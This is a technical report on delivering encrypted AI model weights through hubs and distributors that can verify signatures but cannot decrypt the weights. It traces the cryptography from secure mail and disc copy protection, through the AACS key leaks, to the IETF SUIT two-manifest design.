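# Distributing Encrypted Model Weights Through Intermediaries That Can Verify but Not Read Them

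## The parties, the keys and what each can check

Encrypted weight distribution delivers an AI model through third parties that can check who made the files but cannot read them. The developer encrypts the model's files, signs the result and passes it to a distributor, such as a model hub (a website that hosts models for download), a cloud provider or a reseller. Only customers the developer has approved get a key. Encrypted mail, pay television and firmware updates have long used the same basic cryptography.

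### What weights are and why others carry them unread

Weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in large files that contain little else besides labels. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for weights, reports that Qwen3-32B, an openly published model with about 32 billion weights, takes about 61,900 MiB (roughly 65 gigabytes) of memory to load. Anyone with the files and suitable software can run the model as often as they like, copy it, or train it on other data until it behaves differently, without needing anything further from the developer.

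Many developers therefore keep their weights private. Some want to protect their investment in training large general models such as GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Others, as Zhu and colleagues note, have adapted an open model with medical, legal or financial data, and the adapted weights can be as sensitive as that data.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that AI labs now get requests for valuable models from customers who insist on running them on their own infrastructure, and that a developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract once the weights leave its data centre. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) describes a typical case in which a company wants to query sensitive internal records without letting them leave its machines, while the model's provider wants only an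 approved program to be able to use the weights. A third party may operate the servers. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this purpose, describes in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* a model owner who cannot rule out that a server administrator will copy the model, and an administrator who cannot rule out that the owner's software is malicious.

A developer could still send the files directly to each customer, but many customers already get their models from hubs and clouds. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, also points out that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that puts it into production. Encryption lets the developer use hubs and clouds without trusting them with the contents of the files, so someone who breaks into a hub gets only files they cannot open.

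### Four parties

The developer trains the model, holds the original weights and signs the package it sends out. An intermediary is any party that stores or forwards the package on its way to a recipient. A recipient is a customer the developer has approved to decrypt the weights. An auditor wants to find out what the model does, for instance because a regulator or buyer has asked, and may or may not have a key.

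In this report, a distributor is an intermediary that prepares keys for recipients as well as carrying files, so it has to know who the recipients are. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) instead uses "distributor" for the developer, the party that trains, signs and encrypts the model. In that paper, the model travels either over a network connection or on a storage device that someone puts into the machine, so the intermediary can also be a courier.

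### The cryptographic tools

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length value called a digest. *Special Publication 800-175B*, a 2020 guide to cryptography from the US standards agency NIST, requires that with a good hash function it be infeasible to construct an input that produces a chosen digest, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. To check a file, the sender computes its digest before sending it, and the receiver computes the digest of the file that arrives and compares the two. A match shows that the file did not change on the way only if the receiver got the sender's digest from a safe source, since an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace a digest stored next to it.

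Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to turn readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) and to restore it. The usual algorithm is AES, which works on 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and is fast enough for very large files. Encrypting each block separately would be a mistake because, as NIST warns, an adversary could then swap blocks, possibly without anyone noticing, and repeated patterns in the plaintext would remain visible in the ciphertext.

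Authenticated encryption deals with tampering as well as secrecy. While encrypting, the algorithm also computes a tag, a short checksum that depends on both the data and the key. On decryption the software recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the two differ. Only someone with the key can do this, so the tag is of no use to an intermediary. It is also weak evidence of who made the file. Everyone who has the key can produce valid tags, and a recipient could encrypt altered weights under the key it received and pass them to another recipient as the developer's. (Nor does a valid tag always mean that only one key can open the ciphertext; that separate property is key commitment.)

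Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. Two parties can therefore exchange secrets without first agreeing on a shared key. Public-key algorithms are much slower than symmetric ones, and NIST says that this is why people do not use them on large amounts of data. The standard practice is to encrypt the large file with a symmetric key and use public-key methods only to deliver that key.

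A digital signature reverses the roles of the two keys. To sign data, the developer computes a digest of it and combines the digest with a private signing key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make one, which is the advantage over a tag. NIST recommends separate key pairs for signing and for delivering keys, because using one pair for both may weaken either.

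The checker also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. The checker may not know the authority that certified the developer, but that authority can have a certificate from a better-known one. The checker follows this chain until it reaches an authority whose public key it already holds and trusts. Authorities also publish lists of certificates they have withdrawn early, for example after a private key is stolen.

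### The package, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to deliver one model to three hospitals through a public hub. The procedure below follows *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The draft began as a way to encrypt firmware for small devices and now lists machine learning models as a possible payload. This report adds the hub's check in step 6; in the draft, the receiving device does the checking.

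1. The developer generates a random content key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The developer encrypts the content key separately for each hospital, under a wrapping key that only that hospital can use. The result is three wrapped keys.
3. The developer hashes the encrypted file. This is the ciphertext digest. It can also hash the original weights, which gives a plaintext digest.
4. The developer puts the digests, the wrapped keys and the details of the cipher into a manifest, and signs the manifest.
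5. The developer uploads the encrypted file, the manifest and its certificate to the hub.
6. The hub checks the certificate chain and the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the encrypted file and compares the result with the ciphertext digest.
7. Each hospital downloads the package, repeats the hub's checks, finds its own wrapped key and unwraps it to get the content key.
8. The hospital decrypts the weights. The software checks the tag as it goes, and the hospital can compare the result with the plaintext digest if there is one.

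If the developer and the hospital already share a secret, they use it as the wrapping key in step 2. Otherwise, the developer creates a temporary key pair and derives the wrapping key from the temporary private key and the hospital's public key. The package includes the temporary public key, which the hospital combines with its own private key to derive the same wrapping key.

Wrapping saves a lot of space. In a worked example in the draft, a 16-byte content key becomes a 24-byte wrapped key. At that size, a thousand recipients would need one encrypted file plus about 24 kilobytes of wrapped keys and some labelling. A thousand separately encrypted copies of a 65-gigabyte model would take 65 terabytes. However, all the recipients share the same content key, so a thief who gets it from one hospital can open the file that the hub is offering to everybody. Giving all the recipients the same wrapping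 key as well, which Tschofenig and colleagues strongly discourage, would be worse because its theft would expose every package sent under it.

The ciphertext digest lets the hub check that it has the right encrypted file. The weights are too large to include in the manifest, so the signature covers the digest instead, which ties the manifest to one particular encrypted file. The draft requires a digest in this situation but accepts one of the plaintext alone. With only a plaintext digest, the hub could confirm that the manifest was genuine but not that the accompanying file was the right one. The ciphertext digest also lets recipients reject a damaged or substituted file before decrypting it.

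| Party | Can verify | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, against its own originals | The weights and the content key |
| Intermediary | The signature, the certificate chain and the ciphertext digest | The manifest, but not the weights |
| Recipient | All of that, plus the tag and the plaintext digest | The manifest, the content key and the weights |
| Auditor without a key | The same as an intermediary | The manifest, but not the weights |
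| Auditor with a key | The same as a recipient | The same as a recipient |

An intermediary that can read the manifest still learns the model's size and, by counting the wrapped keys, the number of recipients. It can also keep the ciphertext indefinitely. A NIST guide describes, for an older cipher, how an adversary could copy encrypted data while the cipher is secure and decrypt it years later when it no longer is. The guide adds that large quantum computers would threaten the public-key methods approved when it was written, and the wrapped keys in a package may depend on those methods.

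The protection also ends once a recipient has decrypted the file. A hospital with the plaintext weights can copy them, and so can an intruder on its machines. Some newer systems therefore use a service called a key broker, which releases the content key only to hardware that has proved what software it is running (attestation).

### Origin, integrity and behaviour

"This model is verified" can mean that a particular party signed it, that nobody has changed it since, or that it is safe to use. A signature is evidence for only the first two.

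For example, IBM's *Signature verification* instructs users of its open-weight Granite models to download the files, make sure that none has been added, removed or modified, and then run a tool that checks the signature against a named IBM address. In this family of tools, the signature covers a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. If the check passes, someone with control of that IBM identity signed exactly these files. The check doesn't establish that the signer was authorized, because a signature made with a stolen key would also pass.

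Users do not have to run the check themselves. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, Sigstore expects hubs to verify models and display the result on the model's page, leaving users to decide whether to trust the hub or repeat the check. A hub can also check an encrypted package for users, but it can confirm only that the ciphertext is the one the developer signed, not that it contains the advertised model, or any model.

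Signatures help against models that someone has tampered with. Google (2023) argued that they would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, an altered language model, because either the files would fail verification or the signature would lead back to whoever altered them. *Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain of machine learning models, mentions both the danger that someone swaps a good model for a harmful one and the danger that the maker may have built the model unsafely or trained it on bad data. In the second case, every check passes because the developer signed the flawed weights and nobody altered them.

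More signed information would narrow the gap only a little. OpenSSF plans to extend its signature format to include details such as training data sources and the hardware used. These would still be the developer's own statements, and the signature would establish who made them but not whether they are true.

With open weights, a sceptical user can check the signature and then test the model. When the weights are encrypted, only someone with a key can test it. Tschofenig and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for firmware, where encryption hinders outside companies that look for known vulnerabilities in the code. They suggest that the developer either give these analysts the plaintext before encrypting it or make them authorised recipients. Either way, an auditor needs the developer's cooperation to test anything.

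## 1993 to 2010: mail and broadcast systems wrap one key for many recipients

Under the internet's first standard for secure mail, published in 1993, the sender encrypted each message once and gave every recipient a wrapped copy of the key, as packages of encrypted weights do now. Pay television and video discs later used the same method with customers the sender did not trust, so their designers also had to work out how to cut off a customer whose keys had leaked.

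### One message, many wrapped keys

*Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Linn, 1993) set out the PEM standard, which uses two levels of keys. Each message is encrypted with a new content key, which PEM calls the "data encrypting key". The content key is then encrypted with a wrapping key, the "interchange key", which a sender and recipient normally keep using for some time. The message header has an entry for each recipient, containing the content key wrapped for that recipient.

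The interchange key can be a secret the two parties already share or the recipient's public key. With shared secrets, the sender must also encrypt the message's integrity check separately for each recipient, whereas with public keys one signature is enough for all of them.

PEM performs all its cryptography on the sender's and recipient's side, so it worked with existing mail servers without any change to them. The servers could not read an encrypted message, and they could not verify it either, because PEM encrypts the signature along with the text. PEM also did not hide who was writing to whom or prevent anyone from resending an old message, and both problems still concern anyone who sends files through intermediaries.

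PEM itself did not last, and the body that publishes internet standards now lists Linn's document as historic. The key arrangement survived in the Cryptographic Message Syntax, or CMS, a general format for signed and encrypted data. Housley (1999), in *Cryptographic Message Syntax*, derived it from an earlier format called PKCS #7. The version in Housley (2009), *Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)*, allows four main ways of wrapping the content key:

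- The sender encrypts it directly with the recipient's public key.
- The sender combines its own private key with the recipient's public key to derive a wrapping key that both can compute.
- The sender uses a symmetric wrapping key that the recipient already has.
- The sender derives a wrapping key from a password.

One message can use different methods for different recipients, so a hospital with a certificate and a hospital with only a shared secret could open the same ciphertext.

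Two other features of CMS suit very large files. The wrapped keys come before the encrypted content, so software can process a package in a single pass. The sender can also leave the content out and supply it by other means, so a few kilobytes of key information can travel separately from many gigabytes of ciphertext. When the recipient checks a signature, Housley requires it to compute the digest itself and not rely on the sender's digest.

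### AES Key Wrap

A key and its check value are too long for one AES block, and encrypting the pieces separately would be as unsafe for a key as for a file. In *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Key Wrap Algorithm*, Schaad and Housley (2002) published a method that mixes all the pieces together. They took most of the text from a NIST draft and note that the security claims are the US government's, not their own.

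The algorithm takes a wrapping key of 128, 192 or 256 bits and the key to be wrapped, divided into n blocks of 64 bits, where n is at least two. It also uses a fixed 64-bit starting value, which in hexadecimal is A6 repeated eight times. It works as follows:

1. Put the starting value in a register called A, and the blocks of the content key in registers R1 to Rn.
2. Join A and R1 into a single 128-bit block and encrypt it with AES under the wrapping key.
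3. Put the second half of the result back into R1. Combine the first half with the step number, using the bitwise operation XOR, and put that into A.
4. Do the same with A and each of the other registers in turn, then go through all the registers five more times. The step number keeps rising, from 1 to 6n.
5. Output A, followed by R1 to Rn.

The output is always 64 bits longer than the input. Wrapping a 128-bit content key takes 12 AES operations and produces 24 bytes, the size in the firmware example of Tschofenig and colleagues. Wrapping a 256-bit key takes 24 operations and produces 40 bytes.

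To unwrap the key, the recipient runs the steps backwards and checks the value left in A. If that value differs from the starting value, the software must report an error and release no part of the key. If it matches, the chance that the key is corrupt is 2^-64, or about one in 18 quintillion.

A successful check means that the wrapped key arrived undamaged and that the recipient used the right wrapping key. Like an encryption tag, it doesn't identify the sender. Where the wrapping key comes from a temporary key pair and the recipient's public key, anyone could produce a valid wrapped key, so the developer has to sign the manifest that contains the wrapped keys.

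NIST, which later approved the method, describes it as deterministic. Wrapping the same content key twice under the same wrapping key gives the same output, so an intermediary that finds identical wrapped keys in two packages can tell that the packages share a content key. The original method also needs input in multiples of 64 bits. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Key Wrap with Padding Algorithm* (Housley and Dworkin, 2009) removed that restriction.

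Schaad and Housley warn that a stolen wrapping key does more damage than a stolen content key, because it may expose every key the sender wrapped under it.

### Whether to sign or encrypt first

A sender who wants both secrecy and proof of authorship must choose whether to sign or encrypt first. Davis (2001), in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*, argued that neither order is safe without an additional safeguard, and that all the secure mail standards of the time let people omit it. These included S/MIME, the mail standard that uses CMS, and the popular program PGP.

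Suppose Alice signs the message "The deal is off" and then encrypts it for Bob. Bob can decrypt it, leave her signature in place, and encrypt the signed message again for Charlie, Alice's next business partner. Charlie finds a valid signature and concludes that Alice has cancelled her deal with him. Bob could also send Alice's signed sales plan to a competitor, and she would get the blame for the leak. Davis calls this surreptitious forwarding. It works because Alice's signature covers the text but not the intended recipient's name. The designers of PEM knew that recipients could re-encrypt signed messages, and Linn lists this among the things PEM permits.

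A hospital could do the same with a model if the developer's signature covered only the plaintext weights. It could encrypt them again for a clinic the developer had never approved. The clinic would see a genuine signature and might think its copy was legitimate. A signed manifest that lists the wrapped keys makes this harder to hide, since the clinic would find no entry for itself. The manifest would not stop a clinic from using a copy it knows is unauthorised.

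If Alice encrypts first and signs the ciphertext, Charlie can intercept the message, remove her signature and add his own. Bob then decrypts Alice's idea and credits it to Charlie, who could never read it. In email, Charlie has to stop the original from arriving, but on a public hub he would only have to download the encrypted file and upload it again with his own manifest. The hub's check would pass because Charlie did sign that ciphertext. The S/MIME specification that Davis discusses warns that someone who receives an encrypted and then signed message can confirm that the encrypted block is unaltered, but cannot establish any relationship between the signer and the contents.

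Davis also describes an attack, by Anderson and Needham, in which the recipient cheats. Alice encrypts a short message directly with Bob's public key for RSA, a widely used public-key method, and signs the ciphertext. Bob knows the secret factors of his key. If they are small enough, he can calculate a new public key under which a message he chooses encrypts to the same ciphertext. He registers the new key, and Alice's signature then seems to cover his message. Alice can prevent this by signing either a digest of the plaintext or Bob's public key together with the ciphertext. A plaintext digest in a model's manifest gives the same protection because it ties the developer to one set of weights as well as to one encrypted file.

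Davis offers five repairs. The sender can put the recipient's name in the signed text, put its own name inside the encryption, or include both names. It can also sign again after encrypting, or encrypt again after signing. Each repair makes the inner layer refer to the outer one, so the recipient can detect when someone has replaced the outer layer. Adding names takes almost no computing time but requires a new standard for where the names go. Signing or encrypting twice fits the existing formats but is slower. The recipient's software must require whichever repair the sender uses and warn the user when it is missing.

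The committees behind these standards had discussed surreptitious forwarding and decided not to address it. According to Davis, the PEM group thought that context would usually reveal the forwarding, as when Alice's message began "Dear Bob". It also regarded forwarding as a kind of replay, which no mail system could prevent. On a cryptography mailing list, derek replied to Davis in *crypto flaw in secure mail standards* that the cryptography was fine and the fault was in how applications used it. Davis answered such arguments by saying that ordinary programmers could set up a secure web connection without repairing the protocol themselves, and should be able to expect the same of a mail standard.

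Nobody in this exchange disputed that the attacks work. For model weights, Davis has the stronger argument about who should prevent them, because a weight file has no greeting like "Dear Bob" to show its intended recipient, and the software that loads it will not detect an odd context. The format therefore has to identify the developer and the recipients, and the loading software has to check both.

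### Triple wrapping

Relays can't see a signature that was encrypted along with the message, while a signature added only after encryption provides little evidence about the contents. An optional S/MIME extension lets senders sign both before and after encryption. *Enhanced Security Services for S/MIME* (Hoffman, 1999) calls a message that has been signed, encrypted and then signed again a triple-wrapped message.

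The inner signature covers the original content. It proves who wrote the message and that nobody has changed it since, however many servers have handled it. Only someone who has decrypted the message can check the signature.

The encryption hides the content and anything attached to the inner signature, such as a label that gives the message's security classification. It does not prove who encrypted the message, since anyone can encrypt to a public key.

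The outer signature covers the encrypted body, so a relay can check the signature without a decryption key. A valid signature proves that the outer signer signed that ciphertext and any labels attached to it. A mail server can use such a label to decide where a message may go. Similarly, a hub could read a signed label on an encrypted model and refuse to send the model to customers outside a named group.

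The inner and outer signers can be different parties, and in Hoffman's main example they are. Encrypting for a long mailing list is slow, so a sender can leave the work to a mail list agent, a server that prepares the keys for each member. In this report's terms the agent is a distributor. It goes through these steps:

1. It receives the message as an ordinary recipient and checks the outer signature, if there is one.
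2. It finds its own wrapped key and unwraps the content key.
3. It removes the existing wrapped keys and wraps the content key again for each member of the list.
4. It discards the old outer signature, which the new wrapped keys have made invalid.
5. It signs the new package in its own name and sends it to the members.

The agent does not have to encrypt the content again, and it leaves the inner signature unchanged. It adds its name and the time to a signed history, mainly so that two lists that subscribe to each other don't send the same message back and forth forever.

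The drawback of this convenience is that the agent has the content key and can read everything. Under Hoffman's rules, it is even supposed to look inside the encryption for security labels and apply them before passing the message on. A relay that only forwards a triple-wrapped message does not need this access. Hoffman's design therefore covers both an intermediary that can verify but not read and a distributor that can do both. A sender who wants an intermediary that cannot read the message has to wrap the content key for every recipient itself.

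Because the outer signature is the agent's, list members must decrypt the message and check the inner signature before they know that the original sender wrote it. They also can't tell from the outer signature whom the original sender meant to include.

For this reason triple wrapping doesn't prevent surreptitious forwarding, although it resembles one of Davis's repairs. In his version, Alice makes both signatures, the outer one also covers a digest of Bob's public key, and Bob checks that the two signatures come from the same person. Davis reports that the S/MIME committee wrote the extension for a different purpose, to meet the US Department of Defense's purchasing requirements, which called for security features on mail servers.

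Hoffman also describes signed receipts, which a sender can request and which let the recipient prove that the message arrived and that its signature was valid. A model developer could keep these receipts as a record of who took delivery of the weights. An ordinary CMS signature does not cover the certificate that accompanies it, so an attacker can swap in another certificate for the same public key, perhaps with different limits on the key's use, and the signature will still verify. Hoffman's remedy is to include a digest of the correct certificate in the data that the sender signs.

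### Recipients the sender does not trust

Secure mail is designed for senders who trust their recipients. Davis's Alice worries about forged context, but she has chosen to let Bob read the message. A pay television company or film studio, by contrast, sells to millions of people, each with a decoder at home that contains valid keys, and some of them would like to watch without paying or to sell copies.

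Amos Fiat and Moni Naor formalized the problem in *Broadcast Encryption* (1993). A centre sends one transmission to everybody, and only a chosen set of users should be able to decrypt it, even if some of the others pool their keys. Their simplest scheme makes one key for each user and gives it to everyone except that user. To exclude Alice and Bob, the centre combines Alice's key with Bob's and uses the result as the content key. Every other user has both keys and can compute the content key, but Alice and Bob each lack the key made for them. The centre therefore doesn't have to send any wrapped keys.

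The scheme fails if Alice and Bob cooperate, because each has what the other is missing. Fiat and Naor therefore built larger schemes that withstand any group of up to k excluded users. The number of keys each user stores grows a little faster than k, and the length of the transmission a little faster than k squared, but both grow only slowly with the total number of users. The centre has to guess in advance how many excluded users will cooperate.

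A television decoder that is always connected can receive new keys when the company drops a subscriber, but a disc player may never be online and receives data only from the discs it plays. Lotspiech, in a draft for the Internet Research Task Force, describes such a device as a stateless receiver, which has to work from its original keys and the current disc alone. An offline computer that gets its models on a storage device would be in much the same situation.

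### Revoking a player

Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002) found an efficient way to exclude such devices in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. Their scheme divides the players in advance into many overlapping groups, each with its own key, and gives every player the keys to its groups. To exclude some players, the publisher finds a small number of groups that together contain all the others and none of the excluded ones, then wraps the content key once for each of those groups.

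The older version of this idea arranges the players as the leaves of a binary tree, a diagram that splits in two at each level. Panario, in *Analysis of Revocation Schemes*, credits it to two teams working independently in 1998. Every branching point has a key, and each player holds the keys on the path from its leaf to the top. To exclude player 3 from a group of eight, the publisher wraps the content key three times, once for players 1 and 2 together, once for player 4, and once for players 5 to 8 together.

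Naor and colleagues improved on this with a method called subset difference. Each group consists of all the players below one branching point except those below a second, lower one. "All eight players except number 3" is a single group, so the publisher needs only one wrapped key. To exclude r players, it needs at most 2r − 1 wrapped keys, regardless of how many players there are or how many of the excluded ones collude.

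A player belongs to far too many of these groups to store a key for each, so the scheme generates the keys from one another with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. For each branching point above it, a player gets starting values for the side branches that lead away from its own path. From these it can derive the key of any group it belongs to, but no others. In a tree with N players, each player stores about half the square of log₂ N values.

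The table shows the costs for 1,048,576 players (2 to the power of 20), of which the publisher wants to exclude 1,000.

| Method | Wrapped keys on each disc | Secret values in each player |
|---|---|---|
| A separate wrapped key for each player | 1,047,576 | 1 |
| Tree with a key at each branching point | About 10,000 at most | 21 |
| Subset difference | 1,999 at most | 211 |

A model developer with a few hundred customers does not need the tree methods. It can wrap the key for each customer separately and exclude a customer by leaving that customer's wrapped key out of the next package. The tree methods become useful when each device is a recipient, as with a model built into millions of phones or cars.

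In the basic scheme, the centre that generated the tree holds all the secrets, so a distributor that took over wrapping the keys could read everything. Later schemes use public keys instead. Dodis and Fazio adapted subset difference in this way in *Public Key Broadcast Encryption for Stateless Receivers*. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2013) explain in *Public-Key Revocation and Tracing Schemes with Subset Difference Methods Revisited* that anyone can then encrypt to the permitted users with a public key, although they judged the existing schemes somewhat inefficient because of their key sizes.

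### Finding who leaked

Revocation is useful only if the publisher knows whom to revoke. Benny Chor, Fiat and Naor addressed this problem in *Tracing Traitors* (1994), where a "traitor" is a paying customer who helps build a pirate decoder. Their basic scheme splits the content key into many parts, all of which a decoder needs. Each part has its own row of wrapping keys, and each customer gets one randomly chosen key from every row.

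A pirate decoder must contain at least one key from every row. If ten traitors built it by pooling their keys, at least one of them supplied a tenth or more of the decoder's keys. With 200 keys in each row, an innocent customer's keys would match the decoder's in about one row in 200. Given enough rows, the publisher can open the decoder, compare its keys with the customer records and identify a traitor with very little risk of accusing the wrong person. The drawback is a long message, because the publisher has to encrypt each part of the content key under every key in its row, and both the number of rows and their length increase with the number of traitors the scheme is meant to withstand.

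Naor and colleagues showed how to trace traitors without opening the decoder. The publisher feeds it test discs on which some of the wrapped keys are garbage, and notes when it stops working. This identifies a group whose key the decoder is using. The publisher splits that group in two and repeats the test until it finds a traitor or a way of dividing up the players that leaves the pirate decoder unable to decrypt discs. It can use that division on new discs even if it never identifies a traitor.

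These methods trace only the player's keys. The content key is the same for everyone, so if a traitor leaks that key or the decrypted film, the publisher cannot tell which player it came from. To trace leaked content, the publisher must give customers slightly different copies, as developers have since tried to do with watermarked models.

### AACS, 2006 and 2007

The film industry put revocation into practice with the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protected HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. AACS used a subset-difference tree scheme. Each licensed player had a set of device keys, and each disc carried a block of wrapped keys. A permitted player used its device keys to recover a "media key" from the block, then used the media key to recover the title keys that encrypted the film.

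In December 2006 a member of the Doom9 video forum who called himself muslix64 released a program that decrypted HD DVD films if the user supplied their title keys. He said he had found the keys in the memory of a computer running a licensed software player. He had not broken AES or the tree scheme. A player must hold the title key in memory to show the film, and the owner of a computer can inspect its memory.

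A title key opens only one film. In February 2007 another member, arnezami, published a "processing key", which unwrapped the media key on the discs then on sale. In the tree scheme, this was the key of one group of players. Every group's key unwraps the same media key, so one group's key was enough for all the films. Others extracted device keys from a software player soon afterwards.

The organisation that licensed AACS responded in April 2007 by announcing that it was withdrawing the affected players' keys. The software makers issued updates with new keys, and customers had to install them to play new releases. Discs made after the change carried a new block of wrapped keys, which the old processing key could not open. As designed, revocation shut out the compromised keys without affecting other players.

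A processing key for the new discs was circulating by the end of May, within days of their release. The updated players still ran on ordinary computers and had to hold keys in memory, so the same kind of attack worked again. Each round of revocation took the licensing organisation months to coordinate with software makers and disc manufacturers, while attackers had to find only one player that protected its keys poorly.

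Revocation also had no effect on discs already sold. Nobody can change a disc's key block after manufacture, so the published processing key continued to open every disc it had opened before. Films that people had already decrypted no longer needed a key. Revocation could still protect the studios' new films. A developer that revokes a customer can likewise protect its next model, but the customer keeps the old key, which will still open any copy of the old package.

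## 2017 to 2025: what a distributor can do and check without full authority

A film studio could press the same block of wrapped keys onto its discs for months, but a company that supplies connected devices may gain new recipients every day. It therefore often lets a distributor that knows the devices prepare the keys. The developer then has to decide how much authority to give the distributor. A distributor that can add recipients doesn't necessarily need to read the payload, and it doesn't need to be able to sign software in the developer's name.

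### The SUIT encryption draft

The firmware draft that supplied the packaging steps at the start of this report also deals with this division of work. An early version, *Firmware Encryption with SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and Moran, 2021), covered only firmware. SUIT stands for Software Updates for Internet of Things, the IETF group that wrote the draft. In August 2023 Tschofenig and colleagues listed software, firmware and personalization data as possible payloads, and in September they added machine learning models.

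The draft has not become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its finished standards. In *Last Call* (2024), the IESG, the committee that approves standards, invited final comments on the draft by 2 August of that year. In September 2026, the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page still listed the December 2025 version as waiting in the publication queue for a missing reference. According to the RFC Editor, which runs the queue, the encryption draft depends on the draft for the SUIT manifest format, which depends on a draft about managing updates that had not reached the queue. The delay therefore comes from these other drafts, not from a dispute about the encryption. Until publication, some details remain provisional, including the number that marks the encryption information in a manifest.

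### How many keys to use

The draft compares three arrangements of keys. The table applies them to 1,000 recipients of the 65-gigabyte model from the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Encrypted data to store | What a stolen wrapping key opens | What a stolen content key opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrapping key for everyone | 65 gigabytes | Every package sent under that key | The file everyone downloads |
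| A wrapping key for each recipient and one content key | 65 gigabytes | Every package sent to that recipient | The file everyone downloads |
| A wrapping key and a content key for each recipient | 65 terabytes | Every package sent to that recipient | That recipient's copy only |

Tschofenig and colleagues describe the shared wrapping key as a bad legacy practice. Someone who steals the key can read packages and also encrypt payloads that every device with the key can open. The draft's public-key method doesn't support this arrangement because it assumes that each device has its own key pair.

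They recommend both of the other arrangements. A single content key is efficient when everyone receives the same payload, while separate content keys suit a payload that contains device-specific information or goes to a single recipient.

Separate keys could also help a model developer trace a leak. If a content key appears on a forum, the developer can look up which customer received it. A developer with three hospital customers could easily store the three encrypted copies, which total 195 gigabytes. However, each copy has a different ciphertext digest, so two hospitals can no longer compare those digests to check whether they received the same model.

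### Why a new recipient breaks the signature

Suppose the developer signs a manifest for three hospitals on Monday, and a fourth hospital buys the model on Tuesday. The distributor wraps the content key for the fourth hospital and adds the wrapped key to the manifest. This changes the manifest's digest, so the developer's signature no longer verifies, even though the weights and the ciphertext are unchanged. The mail list agents of the 1990s had the same problem, so they removed the outer signature on a message and added their own.

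Leaving the wrapped keys outside the signature would avoid the problem, but anyone who handled the package could then remove or replace a customer's key. The encryption details also include the name of the cipher, and Tschofenig and colleagues warn that an attacker might change this to a cipher that does not detect tampering. They require recipients to reject any algorithm other than the one specified in their own configuration.

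In ordinary firmware distribution, the distributor replaces the key information and signs the whole manifest again. Devices have to accept that signature as sufficient authority to install whatever the manifest describes, which the draft acknowledges gives the distributor full control over the device. The signing key is also hard to protect, because a distributor that serves many devices has to prepare packages online and so can't keep the key on a computer with no network connection.

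Tschofenig and colleagues recommend using two manifests instead. The developer signs an inner manifest that describes the payload but not its recipients. The distributor signs an outer manifest that contains the wrapped keys and refers to the inner one. In the draft's worked example, the device handles them as follows:

1. It checks the distributor's signature on the outer manifest.
2. It reads the cipher details and the wrapped key from the outer manifest.
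3. It compares the inner manifest with a digest in the outer one, and checks the developer's signature on the inner manifest.
4. It unwraps the content key and decrypts the payload.
5. It hashes the decrypted payload and compares the result with the plaintext digest that the developer signed.

When another customer joins, the distributor makes a new outer manifest and leaves the inner one unchanged. The device has to process one more manifest and verify one more signature, and it needs software that can handle the two manifests together. These requirements may matter on a small sensor, but an extra signature check takes almost no time compared with loading tens of gigabytes of weights.

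### What an intruder at the distributor gains

The two designs differ most when someone breaks into the distributor and can use its keys. The table covers the case where the distributor holds the content key, as in both versions of the draft's basic design.

| What the intruder tries | Distributor signs the whole manifest again | Distributor signs only the outer manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Succeeds | Succeeds |
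| Give the content key to an unapproved customer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Make recipients accept altered weights | Succeeds | Fails if recipients check the developer's plaintext digest |
| Make recipients download and decrypt a useless file | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two-layer design protects the integrity of the model but not its secrecy. An intruder can still encrypt altered weights correctly and sign an outer manifest for them. A recipient that decrypts the altered weights will find that they do not match the inner manifest, reject them and go back to the correct version.

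Tschofenig and colleagues point out that an attacker can drain a battery-powered device and wear out its memory by repeatedly supplying the wrong payload, even if the device rejects it each time. Checking the ciphertext digest first stops an attacker who can only swap files on a server. But an intruder who can sign outer manifests could defeat this check by including the useless file's correct ciphertext digest, unless the recipient requires a ciphertext digest signed by the developer.

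The protection against altered weights also depends on comparing the plaintext digest, a check that implementers might leave out. The draft's decision chart for payload checks requires no further integrity check if the payload arrives separately from the manifest, battery exhaustion is not a concern, and the cipher is an authenticated one such as AES-GCM, because the tag already provides one. But an intruder who has the content key can produce a valid tag, so software for a two-layer package should follow the worked example and compare the plaintext digest as well, whatever cipher it uses.

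The two layers also change what a hub can verify. In the worked example, the developer signs only the plaintext digest, and the distributor's outer manifest covers the encrypted payload. By checking both signatures, the hub can confirm that the distributor supplied this ciphertext, but it has to trust the distributor's claim that the ciphertext contains the developer's model. If the developer instead encrypts the weights itself and signs the plaintext and ciphertext digests in the inner manifest, the distributor adds only wrapped keys, and the hub can again compare the encrypted file with a digest signed by the developer.

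### Keeping the distributor from reading the weights

Like a mail list agent, a distributor that wraps the content key can read what it distributes. In the March 2024 version of the draft, the author either gets the recipients' key information from the distributor and does the encryption itself, or treats the distributor as the first recipient and lets it decrypt the payload and encrypt it again. Tschofenig and colleagues note that the second option is more flexible when the set of devices changes, but requires the author to trust the distributor.

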